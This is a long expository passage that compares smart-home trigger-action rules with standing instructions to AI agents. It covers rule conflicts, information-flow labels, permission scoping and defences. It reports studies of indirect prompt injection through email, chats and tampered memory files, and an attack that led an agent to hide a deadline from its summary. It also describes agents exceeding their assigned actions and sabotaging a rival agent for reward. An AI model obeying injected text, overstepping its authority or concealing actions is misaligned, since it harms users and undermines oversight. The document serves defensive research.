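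Some participants may also have misunderstood the patterns. McCall and colleagues asked them which of four sets of rules contained a given pattern, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When two rules plainly shared an action, 83% picked the right set. For chains, only 37% did, though 58% said the pattern was easy to understand. For loops, 81% were right in one group of examples but only 47% in another. Few people could be expected to find the Wi-Fi and alarm problem without help. Most participants seemed to accept this, because for each pattern between 66% and 89% said they would use a tool that looked for it.

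If warnings work best when they refer to the user's own wishes, users have to be able to state those wishes. The other 174 participants tried this by filling in templates, and their success depended on the wording. Asked to express that the windows should be closed when it rains, 98% of those who used the template "I always/never want ___" succeeded. With "___ and ___ should always/never occur together", only 37% did. Everyone who chose "always" in that template got it wrong, because "Closed windows and rain should always occur together" also forbids closing the windows on a dry day. Even so, stating a property may be easier than writing the rules to achieve it. In the AutoTap study, novices made significantly fewer mistakes when they expressed what they wanted as properties.

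The content of a warning also matters. McCall and colleagues told some participants only that a rule was missing, and told others what state the home would be in when the rule was needed. In a scenario about windows, 19% of the first group and 50% of the second wrote the right rule. A full list of the events leading up to the problem did no better than the bare warning. For the lost invoices, an agent would probably do well to say, "If the disk fills up, I'll delete 14 invoices that aren't backed up." Telling the user that instructions 1, 2 and 4 interact would help much less.

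### Contradictions, duplicates and loops in agents' work

An agent's instructions can combine in the same ways, even though the agent doesn't follow arrows on a graph. Suppose the user's instruction file says, "Ask me before you delete anything", and the user later adds, "Always keep at least 50 GB free." The second instruction creates a condition bypass because it gives the agent a reason to delete files without asking.

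An AI agent has an advantage over a rule engine when instructions conflict. A rule engine carries out two opposite commands in whatever order they arrive, whereas an agent processes both instructions together and may detect the conflict. It can then ask the user which to follow, or choose the safer one. But it may also resolve the conflict without telling the user, and do so differently another time, which makes its behavior harder to reproduce than a rule engine's.

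TAPFixer's approach to contradictory properties could also work for instructions to agents. "Close the windows when it rains" and "open the windows when there is carbon monoxide" can't both hold if there is carbon monoxide while it is raining. Yu and colleagues rank the properties, with carbon monoxide above rain, and repair the higher one first. A user could rank instructions in the same way by adding one sentence, "If these conflict, asking me comes first," though how reliably an agent follows such a ranking needs testing.

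Duplicated scheduled jobs are another likely problem. Someone who asks in March for a nightly backup might ask again in June in different words. To avoid creating a second job, the agent has to check the existing jobs and recognise that one already does the same thing.

Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related ability in *ClawForge*. They gave seven models 362 office tasks involving a task board, calendar, email and files, in which some of the work was already done, out of date or wrong. On tasks that mainly tested whether an agent avoided creating duplicates, every model succeeded at least 95% of the time. The tasks concerned existing entries in general, so applying the results to scheduled jobs is an inference.

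Success varied much more between models when the agent had to resume interrupted work. In one such task, the user said that parts of the job were already done and should be left alone, so the agent only had to create a missing file and send an email. Across these tasks, success ranged from 17% for Kimi-K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that started without checking what was already there tended to duplicate the existing task and calendar entry. An agent that stopped halfway through entering an invoice could likewise duplicate an entry in the payments sheet when it resumed.

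Replacing an outdated entry was harder still. The agent had to remove the old entry and create the correct one, and even the best model did both in only 17.4% of cases. Models often did just one. Changing a standing instruction requires the same two steps. If the user moves the backup from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m., an agent that doesn't remove the old job leaves two backups running, and one that removes it without creating the new job leaves none. Newer models may do better than the seven tested, but users can check for either error by asking for a list of all scheduled jobs after any change.

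Action loops resemble one of the most common complaints about agents, that they keep running without making progress, but the causes can be quite different. In the loop between the phone calls and the calendar, each rule finishes its job and triggers the next. The fault is in the set of rules, so a checker can find it before anything runs. An agent, by contrast, may keep running within a single task because the model keeps choosing steps that don't help. Lai and colleagues saw a mild form of this. On tasks with reference solutions of six to eight steps, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between about 16 and 20, although these counts are rough because they came from partly overlapping runs. They report that extra steps in such work were often repeated inspections or further changes that brought the task no closer to completion. Comparing instructions would not predict this, so the remedy has to be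 a limit on the run itself, such as the 25-step limit Lai and colleagues set for every attempt.

Even a single standing instruction can also produce a true loop. Under the careful version of the disk instruction, the agent moves old installers to the trash whenever more than 450 GB is in use. On most computers, files in the trash still take up space, so usage stays above the threshold, and the agent may start again at every check and send the user another list. A checker could catch this if it had information about how the trash works, which the instruction doesn't mention.

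### Translating free text before checking it

iRuler and TAPFixer can search exhaustively because a platform offers a fixed list of triggers and actions. Free text has no such list, so something has to translate each instruction first. For the four sample instructions, a simple translation might record what starts each one and what it changes:

| Instruction | Starts because of | Changes |
|---|---|---|
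| 1. Clear out old downloads | disk usage | Downloads, disk usage |
| 2. Save invoices | new email | Downloads, payments sheet, disk usage |
| 3. Mute notifications | calendar | notifications |
| 4. Back up Documents | clock | backup copies, perhaps disk usage |

Ordinary software could do the checking from here. It would report that instructions 2 and 4 can each trigger instruction 1, and that instruction 1 may delete what instruction 2 has saved. But it would miss that muted notifications could hide the agent's questions, because those questions don't appear in any of the four instructions.

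Mistakes in the translation carry through to the check. Wang and colleagues met a small version of this problem with IFTTT, which describes its triggers and actions in short sentences but doesn't list which actions affect which triggers. Assuming that every action in a service could set off every trigger in it gave 6,637 connections, most of them false. They trained a program to judge the connections from the descriptions. The version they preferred removed 72% of the false connections but also missed 9.2% of the real ones. The descriptions were brief and in a standard style, and a person's instructions to an agent are likely to vary much more.

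Language models are an obvious choice for the translation, and researchers have already paired them with checkers. AutoIoT, from 2024, used a language model to generate smart-home rules and formal verification to check them. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) reports that AutoIoT could handle contradictions between rules but did not model how devices affect their surroundings.

SHACR stores the home as a graph of rooms, devices and rules, with arrows for physical effects that no rule mentions. In the paper's main example, a robot vacuum cleans the hallway of an empty apartment and sets off the motion sensor. Under one rule, movement means that somebody is home, and another rule then unlocks the front door. The graph includes the missing link, an arrow from the running vacuum to the motion sensor. A language model receives the part of the graph for one apartment, looks for conflicts,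 explains them and proposes repairs. It can't change the graph until the user approves.

Marghalani and colleagues tested SHACR on 203 rules in 70 apartments. They measured its accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of real conflicts found. The language model scored 0.59 alone and 0.79 with the graph, where it made 36.7% fewer errors. Adding a few worked examples to the instructions raised the score with the graph to 0.95 but barely helped the model without it.

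The researchers' conclusion that structured knowledge matters far more than the wording of the prompt goes a little too far, because the examples added almost as much to the score (0.16) as the graph did (0.20). It is fairer to say that the examples showed the model how to use information that only the graph supplied. The test also averaged only about three rules per apartment, so it provides little evidence about someone with 30 standing instructions, among which the longer chains would appear.

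SHACR also gives up the guarantee that a model contains no violations if a model checker has searched every state and found none. A language model reading a graph may overlook a conflict. Both methods depend on the model or graph being complete, so a person or program has to include the arrow from the vacuum to the motion sensor.

Listing every effect is harder for an agent that controls a computer than for the devices in an apartment. A heater has a few known effects, but an agent told to "clear out" a folder might delete the files, compress them or move them to Documents. If it moves them, the nightly backup will copy them too, and backups on the same disk will fill it faster. A checker that had recorded the instruction as "deletes files" would miss this. Checking the script or list of commands that the agent intends to run would be more reliable, because the agent has already chosen what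 to do by then. If the agent interprets the instruction afresh each time, the check would have to be repeated on every run.

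## Controlling who can set off an action and where data goes

Even if an instruction doesn't conflict with any other, it can let the wrong person set off an action or see the result. For example, instruction 2 runs whenever an invoice arrives by email, so anyone who knows the user's email address can set it off. Security researchers look for such weaknesses using information-flow analysis, which tracks where information comes from and where it goes.

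### Labels for secrecy and trust

Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, applied this method to IFTTT rules, which the service then called recipes. They gave each trigger and action a secrecy label, which records who could know that the event took place, and an integrity label, which records who could cause it. Software can then compare the trigger's labels with the action's and flag any flow from private to public or from untrusted to trusted.

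The secrecy labels have three levels. "Private" covers what only the user knows, such as the emails they receive, and "public" covers what anyone can see. The middle level has two restricted groups: people close enough to see or hear a device, and people with online access, such as the user's Facebook friends. A rule violates secrecy if information flows from a more restricted label to a less restricted one. A flow between the two middle groups is also a violation, because the people in a user's kitchen aren't the same as their Facebook friends.

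The rule "If I take a new photo, upload it to Flickr as a public photo" violates secrecy because its trigger is private and its action is public. Only the user sees a new photo on their phone, but anyone browsing Flickr, a photo-sharing site, can see the upload. Someone might set up this rule for a road trip, forget to remove it, and later publish a photo of their passport.

The integrity labels run from "trusted", for events that only the user should be able to cause, to "untrusted", for events that anyone could cause. One of the levels in between, "trusted other", covers sources that the user doesn't control but that outsiders could hardly manipulate, such as the weather or a major newspaper. A rule violates integrity if its trigger is less trusted than its action.

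For example, one rule changes the user's phone wallpaper whenever someone posts an image in a particular Reddit forum. Anyone with a Reddit account can post there, so the trigger is untrusted. Only the user should be able to change the wallpaper, so the action is trusted. The rule violates integrity because it lets a stranger put an embarrassing picture on the user's phone.

Some labels depend on settings the researchers couldn't see, such as whether a Google Drive folder is private or shared with housemates. In these cases they assigned every label that might apply. They called a violation definite if every combination of labels was unsafe, and "maybe" if only some were.

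### From half of all rules to a few per cent

Surbatovich and colleagues examined the 19,323 unique rules that IFTTT users had shared publicly by May 2016. They found 9,637 (49.9%) potentially unsafe, or 37.0% counting only definite violations. About a third of all the rules had integrity violations, and just over a quarter had secrecy violations.

Many of the flagged flows were harmless. The most common integrity violation ran from "trusted other" to "trusted", as when a story on a news site controls someone's lights. The researchers examined a random sample of 200 flagged rules and couldn't think of a realistic harm for a little more than a third of them. Most of the others risked embarrassment or the leak of personal information. About 13% posed a digital security risk, and about 10% a physical risk. For example, a rule that turns off the lights when the last family member leaves could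 show a burglar that the house is empty.

A collection of published rules doesn't show who uses them or with what settings. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) therefore collected the 732 applets that 28 people had installed and surveyed those people about them. A few applets had several actions, so the researchers counted 743 rules.

Their automated analysis, which used slightly finer labels, flagged 57% of the rules. But after reading the rules' titles and the participants' answers, they concluded that just over 3% of all the rules could realistically lead to a secrecy harm and that 8.6% posed a serious integrity risk.

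Most of the difference came from details that the labels left out. For all 41 rules in the survey that used Google Drive, Google Sheets or Dropbox, the participant said the files were not shared with anyone. Several rules used an action for sending email to other people, which looks like a leak, but judging by their titles, the participants were probably emailing themselves, for instance with a shopping list. Of the rules with integrity violations, 64% only added to a log or notified the user, so a stranger who set them off would do little damage.

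The lower figures are uncertain too. The 8.6% includes about 40 rules that started an automation outside IFTTT, which the researchers could not inspect and recommended treating with caution. The 28 participants came from home-automation forums, and 27 were men. Forum readers may configure their rules more carefully than most people, or may have more rules. The study is good evidence that judging rules by labels alone greatly overstates the risk, but it can't show what share of all rules are dangerous.

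### People who never agreed to the rule

Cobb and colleagues also found risks that the labels missed. In 162 rules (22%), people other than the owner ("incidental users") were likely to set off the trigger. One rule wrote a journal entry whenever it detected a particular person's presence. Another ran whenever the front door was locked, which left a record of when family members came and went. A third sent an alert when it detected motion outside, and might have recorded the neighbours' schedules if its sensor covered a shared pavement.

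The automated analysis had classified 53 of these 162 rules as safe. Its labels protect the owner's information from other people, so they don't protect a babysitter whose phone sets off a rule by joining the household's Wi-Fi. The researchers saw no sign that any participant was monitoring people abusively, but they noted that the same rules could do serious harm in an abusive relationship.

Nearly all participants (96%) believed their applets were safe. When the researchers explained secrecy and integrity violations, only six became more cautious. Four participants had experienced a problem with an applet, but the causes were malfunctions and faulty settings. In one case, a phone sent an out-of-date location while its owner was at Disneyland, and a rule unlocked the front door at home.

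In *If This Context Then That Concern*, Saeidi, Calvert and colleagues (2022) tested whether prompting people to think about where and how they would use a rule would help them notice more risks. They recruited 386 people online and analysed the answers of 353. Each participant judged seven of 49 smart-home applets, which the researchers had selected because they saw a potential risk in each. After reading only an applet's description, participants rated their concern at 2.42 out of 5 on average, and the most common answer was "not at all concerned".

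The researchers then asked about particular circumstances, such as which room the device was in, the time of day, and who could use it or see the result. Every participant became more concerned in at least one of them. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers compared the first rating with the highest of several later ones, which will often be higher by chance.

The differences between circumstances are more convincing. Average concern was 2.16 when the participant's spouse could use the applet and 3.02 when an outsider could, so context could reassure people as well as worry them. Participants were also better at noticing direct leaks than indirect ones. They worried about applets that posted their location online, but 68% had little or no concern about one that sent an email whenever the thermostat switched to "away", even though that email reveals that the house is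 empty.

Warnings about risky flows, like those about conflicting instructions, should therefore be concrete, for example, "Anyone who can email you will be able to add a row to your payments sheet."

### What an outsider controls

For instruction 2, the secrecy labels raise little concern. The email, the Downloads folder and the payments sheet are all private, unless the user has shared the sheet with someone such as an accountant. The integrity labels do show a violation, because the trigger is untrusted (anyone can send an email), but only the user should be able to add files to the computer or rows to the sheet.

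Surbatovich and colleagues discuss a similar IFTTT rule, which saves every email attachment to a OneDrive cloud folder. If the user syncs several devices with the folder, one malicious attachment will reach all of them. The user may then open it because they no longer see the suspicious email it came with.

Suppose an ordinary rule carried out instruction 2. An outsider could trigger it by sending an email, and could choose some of the data, such as the attached file and the amount in the new row. But whatever the email contained, the rule would only save a file and add a row, because its author had fixed those actions in advance.

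An agent has to read the email to decide whether it is an invoice. The language model receives the user's instructions and the email as the same kind of text, so it may follow anything in the email that is worded as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the text where the agent will find it and doesn't have to contact the agent directly. The attacker may then influence what the agent does with any of its tools and accounts. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) adds that once an agent has accepted a changed goal, that goal can affect its planning for the rest of the task.

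This makes prompt injection a wider integrity problem than the one in rules. A stranger might use a rule to put a false invoice in the sheet, but might get an agent to forward the whole sheet or change files unrelated to invoices.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that an attacker can also succeed without any hidden instruction. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice gives the attacker's account number, so the agent can follow the user's request exactly and still pay the wrong person.

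### How often injected text works

OpenClaw's users and developers know about the problem. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies security weaknesses reported on Reddit and GitHub, and 16.7% of them involved some form of injection. A reported weakness may not have been exploited, so researchers have to stage attacks to measure how often they work.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine with real email, chat and web access, using test accounts and a small amount of cryptocurrency. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models. The attackers' goals included forwarding a summary of private emails, switching off the firewall and transferring money. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, and in 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least resistant. The source of the text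 made a much larger difference:

| Where the agent found the text | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate with any of the five models | Highest success rate with any of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Public code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Documents on the computer | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| A public online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 20% |

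Group chats did so badly because OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in the group to the model as user messages, whereas it marked text from emails and files as tool output. In effect, it gave strangers' messages the wrong integrity label, and switching to a more resistant model made no difference.

Email was safer, but a 2% success rate is still a concern for an agent with a standing instruction to read every incoming message, since an attacker can send as many emails as they like. The rates are rough because the researchers chose the attacks and report one result for each attack and model. Newer versions of the tested models may do better.

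*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

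The researchers describe these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates count each attempt separately, so they understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Contestants eventually beat even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

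The condition about the final reply matters for standing instructions. In one scenario, an email led an agent to mark a separate message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary for the user. Someone who saw only the summary would have no reason to suspect anything. This may be one reason so few of the users Mittal and colleagues surveyed had known an agent to expose information.

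Injected text can do lasting damage if it gets into the files that an agent reads at the start of each session. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected the agent OpenClaw to real Gmail and Stripe (payment) accounts and tested four models in 12 harmful scenarios. With the agent's files intact, the harmful action went ahead in 24.6% of cases on average. After the researchers tampered with the agent's memory, its instruction files or its add-on skills, this rose to between 64% and 74%, depending on which they changed.

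The researchers made most of these changes by sending the agent requests, and the rest by installing skills. The higher figures therefore measure how much damage altered files can do, not how often a stranger could alter them by email. They are still a strong argument against letting an agent copy text from an incoming message into its own standing instructions.

### Labels return as a defence

Many defences train the model to resist injected text or use a filter to catch it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. These results explain the interest in defences that still work when the model has been fooled.

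Information-flow labels are one such defence, and researchers have revived them for agents with almost the same definitions. Surbatovich and colleagues asked who could know about an event and who could cause it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes labels that record who may observe a piece of data and what sources influenced it. But an agent's labels have to follow the data through every step, because nobody knows the steps in advance.

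Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, show how to combine labels when an agent combines data. Each piece of data has a set of permitted readers and a set of possible writers. If people A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only the people in both sets may read a summary of the two:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

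For writers, the sets add up, because anyone who could have changed either document could have influenced the summary:

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

Ordinary software then checks each tool call before it runs. One policy lets the agent send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The other lets the agent take a consequential action, such as emailing an outside address, only if nothing untrusted influenced that action. The model can't override these checks because the software runs them.

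The second policy would make a simple agent nearly useless. Nobody can tell which parts of the text a model has read influenced its answer, so once the agent has read one email from a stranger, the software must treat everything the agent does next as untrusted. The agent could then read an invoice, for example, but not record it.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, gets round this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Applied to instruction 2, it might work like this:

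1. The main model receives the user's instruction and asks for the new email. The software stores the email and gives the model only a name for it, such as "email 1".
2. The main model asks a second, isolated model whether email 1 is an invoice. The second model reads the text but has no tools, and the software forces its answer to be yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the main model asks the second model for the amount, which must be a number.
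4. The main model calls the tool that adds a row and refers to the amount by name. The software fills in the number after checking the labels.

An attacker may still fool the second model, but a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is too little to hold a new instruction. A policy can therefore let such an answer influence an action even where it wouldn't let free text do so. It can also set different conditions for different parts of a tool call. For example, it could require the choice of spreadsheet to come from the user but let the amount come from the email. The outsider can then do roughly what they could with a rule, which is to decide when a fixed action runs and supply some of its data.

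### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a simulated environment that many of these studies use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo combines ordinary tasks with injected ones, in more than 900 pairings covering office work, banking, travel and team chat. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. It also completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies, by 8% with GPT-4o and by 16% with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks switched off, some attacks got through, and FIDES's extra machinery reduced task success by 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

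Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, is stricter. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The software then checks the labels along every path in the plan and carries it out, and the model can't revise it. Later requests can reuse stored results, which keep their labels, so an untrusted invoice fetched on Monday is still labeled untrusted when another request uses it on Tuesday.

With the label checks on, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of ordinary tasks that SPA completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the test in which users made several related requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, and task success fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute the loss mainly to tasks users want in which an action must depend on outside data, such as recording an emailed invoice.

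Zhao and colleagues took a less general approach on their real machine. They combined a filter for suspicious text with rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to 0%. It interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in a separate set of ordinary tasks. But the researchers had written seven of the rules to protect the resources their own attacks targeted, and they warn that the results don't show general protection. They also expect more interruptions for users who have more to protect.

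Papers on other systems report similar success against attacks, with caveats. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that a defence called CoDA kept attack success at 0% even when attackers adapted to it, but the test supplied an ideal policy for each task. A real user would need another source for that policy. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that a system called TACIT blocked every injection on AgentDojo except one. In that case, the user had asked for a booking at one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation, which the test counted as a successful attack.

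These defences also leave some leaks open. FIDES checks what an agent sends but not what an observer could infer from its choice of actions. If an agent books a taxi only when a private email mentions a hospital appointment, somebody who sees the booking may learn about the appointment, even though the agent never shared any of the email's text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that this kind of guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they largely are in language-model agents. Costa and colleagues accepted the gap because closing it would rule out too many useful actions.

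### Flows that the user wants

Labels have carried over from rules to agents more completely than most remedies in this field, but they have kept their main weakness, which is that they flag many flows the user wants. Cobb and colleagues could dismiss most flagged rules after reading a title or asking whether a folder was shared. Software that protects an agent has to decide before each action, and a false alarm stops the user's work instead of adding a false entry to a researcher's list.

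The same conflict affects an agent's stored files. Wang, Tu and colleagues told agents to get their owner's approval before changing their memory or instruction files. The success rate of malicious changes fell from 87% to 5%, but the agents also made almost none of the legitimate changes, such as noting a contact's details. The agents apparently couldn't tell the two apart, and a user who wants an agent to learn their preferences would soon turn this protection off.

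Surbatovich and colleagues suggested letting users mark a flagged flow as knowingly accepted. This makes sense for agents too, provided the permission is narrow. Permission to "trust my email" would remove the protection. For instruction 2, the user could instead let the agent copy amounts from emails into one column of one spreadsheet, marked as unconfirmed, but not let anything in an email determine where the agent sends anything. The agent could ask for this permission once, when the user gives the instruction, by describing who will be able to add a row.

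Such a permission doesn't protect other people from the user. Costa and colleagues, like Girrens and Wang, treat the user's own request as trusted, so their systems would probably allow an agent to log when a family member comes home. The earlier analysis similarly did not flag many of the rules that monitored incidental users.

A label can record that a stranger supplied the account number on an invoice, but it can't show whether the invoice is genuine. The stranger's involvement is a good reason to have the agent compare that number with the supplier's earlier invoices and ask the user about any change before paying.

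## Limiting what the agent may do

An agent can delete a tax folder only if it has access to that folder. Permissions limit what software can do, so they still protect the user when an instruction is badly worded or an outsider has interfered. Users can also state prohibitions, such as "never delete anything in Documents", which limit what the agent should do with the access it has. Researchers studied permissions and prohibitions for trigger-action rules years before people began giving instructions to agents.

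### Tokens that allowed more than any rule needed

When a user connects a service such as Google Drive to IFTTT, the service gives IFTTT an access token, a string of characters that IFTTT presents instead of the user's password whenever a rule uses the service. The token's permissions determine what IFTTT can do with the service.

*Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017) examined what these tokens permitted. IFTTT's rules for Google Drive could upload a file, create a document, add text to a document or add a row to a spreadsheet. No rule could delete a file, but the token allowed it. Similarly, the token for Particle, which makes small programmable chips, let IFTTT replace the software on a user's chip, though no rule could do this.

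To measure the excess permissions, the researchers obtained tokens with the same permissions as IFTTT's. They called each function of a service once with a valid token and once with an invalid one. Many calls failed either way because the researchers had filled them with random data, but they could tell whether the valid token had permission by comparing the error messages.

The researchers tested 941 functions across 24 services. For 18 of the services (75%), the token permitted functions that no IFTTT trigger or action needed, an average of 26 per service. The 24 services were not a random sample of the 297 on IFTTT at the time, and 16 of them controlled physical devices. But together the 24 accounted for about 80% of the rules that used any service the researchers could have measured. The researchers treated a function as needed if any rule could have used it, so their count understates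 the unnecessary access granted by, for example, someone whose only rule added rows to a spreadsheet.

Users could do little about this, because 122 of the 128 services whose permission screens the researchers recorded let them grant only all permissions or none. The excess permissions did no harm while IFTTT worked properly, but anyone who broke into IFTTT could have used the tokens to delete files or reprogram devices.

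Fernandes and colleagues designed and built an alternative that ties each token to one rule:

1. The user connects each service once, through an app on their own phone. The phone keeps a broad "transfer token", which can only obtain narrower tokens.
2. When the user creates a rule, the app obtains tokens for that rule alone. The action token permits one function with particular settings, such as sending email to a given address. The user's choice in the app counts as consent, so no further permission screen appears.
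3. The app sends only the narrow tokens to the cloud service that runs the rules.
4. When the trigger occurs, the service that detected it signs a record with the time. The service that performs the action checks the signature, the time, the function and its settings before it does anything.

An attacker who took over the cloud service could then run the user's own rules when their triggers occurred, but could not delete files. The attacker could still read the data that passed through. The checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each run. The main obstacle is that every connected service would have to support the new tokens.

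### Why an agent's permissions are harder to narrow

The same approach suggests a short list of permissions for each of the four sample instructions:

| Instruction | Access it seems to need | What broader access would also allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear out old downloads | read disk usage, list Downloads, move its files to the trash | deleting files anywhere on the disk |
| 2. Save invoices | read new email, add files to Downloads, add rows to one sheet | sending or deleting email, changing earlier payments |
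| 3. Mute notifications | read the calendar, change one setting | cancelling meetings |
| 4. Back up Documents | read Documents, write to the backup folder | overwriting the original files |

The middle column is a guess about how the agent will do each job. A platform can issue a token for exactly the function that a rule names, but an agent chooses its steps only after it starts. To find out whether an installer in Downloads is still needed, it might have to check which programs are on the computer, which means reading files outside that folder. The agent may be unable to finish the job at 3 a.m. if the user hasn't allowed this, but allowing everything that might be useful would restore most of the excess permissions.

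Products may also lack a way to set narrow limits. Ge found that the March 2026 version of OpenClaw had no fine-grained permissions within its working folder. For example, an add-on could not have access to the project files without also having access to the agent's memory.

Permissions that are reasonable individually can be unsafe in combination. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and email outsiders, which together let it send the documents out. In Muruaga's design, the user declares the purpose of a task at the start, including which files and kinds of action are relevant and which files are off limits. Software outside the model then checks every action against this declaration and the agent's previous actions.

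Muruaga inserted harmful actions directly into the agents' work to test the software rather than the model's judgement. Checking actions against the declared purpose cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%. It also lowered success on ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

Someone also has to write the declaration, and an agent could draft it before starting. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes AuthBench, a test of a related skill, in which coding agents write file-access policies and are scored on whether the policies permit enough for the task and no more. For a standing instruction, the user could approve one such policy and leave it in force, which is close to what Fernandes and colleagues did with rules.

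### Permitted but not assigned

An agent that is allowed to delete files in Downloads can still delete the wrong ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that stayed in the folder they were allowed to use but did more than the practitioners expected.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines the problem with two sets. *P* contains every action the system permits, and *D* contains the actions the agent's instructions assign to it. A violation is any action in *P* but not in *D* that changes something. In human organisations, an engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has done something wrong even if the system allowed it.

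In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep in this way. They collected 44 real cases and built 286 test tasks from them. For each task, they specified the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions went beyond it. The agent could always take a forbidden action, but never needed to in order to complete the task. In one task, the user wants help with a program that won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum, but not post there. An agent that publishes the user's code in a reply has overstepped, even if it then reports the right fix.

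Four models, each running in three agent systems, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, agent system and amount of reasoning. More reasoning made almost no difference on average (19.1% against 19.3%). Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the researchers planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so defences against prompt injection would leave much of the problem unsolved. On matched tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the action did direct harm (17.9%) as when it didn't (20.8%).

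Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, and the others in 21.6%. Some of the difference is probably because the simulated user refused any proposal outside the assignment, and agents that ask may be more cautious anyway. The 19.2% figure doesn't apply to everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures. *DelegationBench* adds that the test measures only overreach, so an agent's score wouldn't suffer if it asked needless questions.

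Kanchi studied what leads an agent to overstep. In the main experiment, two agents each had to get a software release through its tests before a deadline, on machines they shared. Each agent could cancel the other's work, although its instructions assigned it only its own release. In the competitive version, an agent with score *S*ᵢ whose rival had score *S*ⱼ received this reward:

*R*ᵢ = 50 + (*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ)/2

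If an agent's release failed (0) and its rival's succeeded (100), the agent would get nothing. If the agent sabotaged the rival and brought its score down to 0 too, the agent would get 50.

Kanchi ran each of three models 52 times in each of eight conditions. When the list of suggested actions left out the rival's release, no agent touched it in any condition, even though the tool to do so was available. When the list included the action and the agents were competing, the three models took it in 3, 6 and 20 of 52 runs. When the list also stated what the action would achieve, the counts rose to 48, 18 and 52.

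Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never overstepped in 100 combined runs. But they mostly explained their refusal by citing the harm to the other agent, and much less often by saying that the release was not theirs. They might therefore be less careful when overstepping seems harmless, such as when tidying a folder that nobody asked them to touch.

Someone clearing a disk has no rival agent, so these rates don't apply to the sample instructions. The finding about the list is more useful because it suggests that developers shouldn't show an agent actions that its job doesn't require.

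Kanchi also tested software that blocked an agent from acting on anything not assigned to it. In a second simulation, about handling security incidents, the software stopped all the violations. Without it, two models had caused the rival to miss deadlines it could have met, in 15 and 14 of 40 runs. With it, that number fell to zero for both. But the software still let an agent exaggerate the severity of its own incident to get ahead of its rival, because that incident was assigned to it. Limiting where an agent may act on a home computer has the same weakness. An agent confined to the Downloads folder can still delete the only copy of an invoice saved there.

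### Approving requests without reading them

If nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, the obvious alternative is to have it ask before each risky one. Fernandes and colleagues foresaw that separate tokens for every rule would require many more permission screens, so they treated the user's choice in the app as consent. The user makes no such choice for an agent's steps, so each step may need its own request.

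Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so this figure doesn't show how often users approve without reading. In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

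The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files. Some may also have read the command without understanding it. Anthropic published the results while it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. Still, the decline over a session fits other evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests after seeing many of them.

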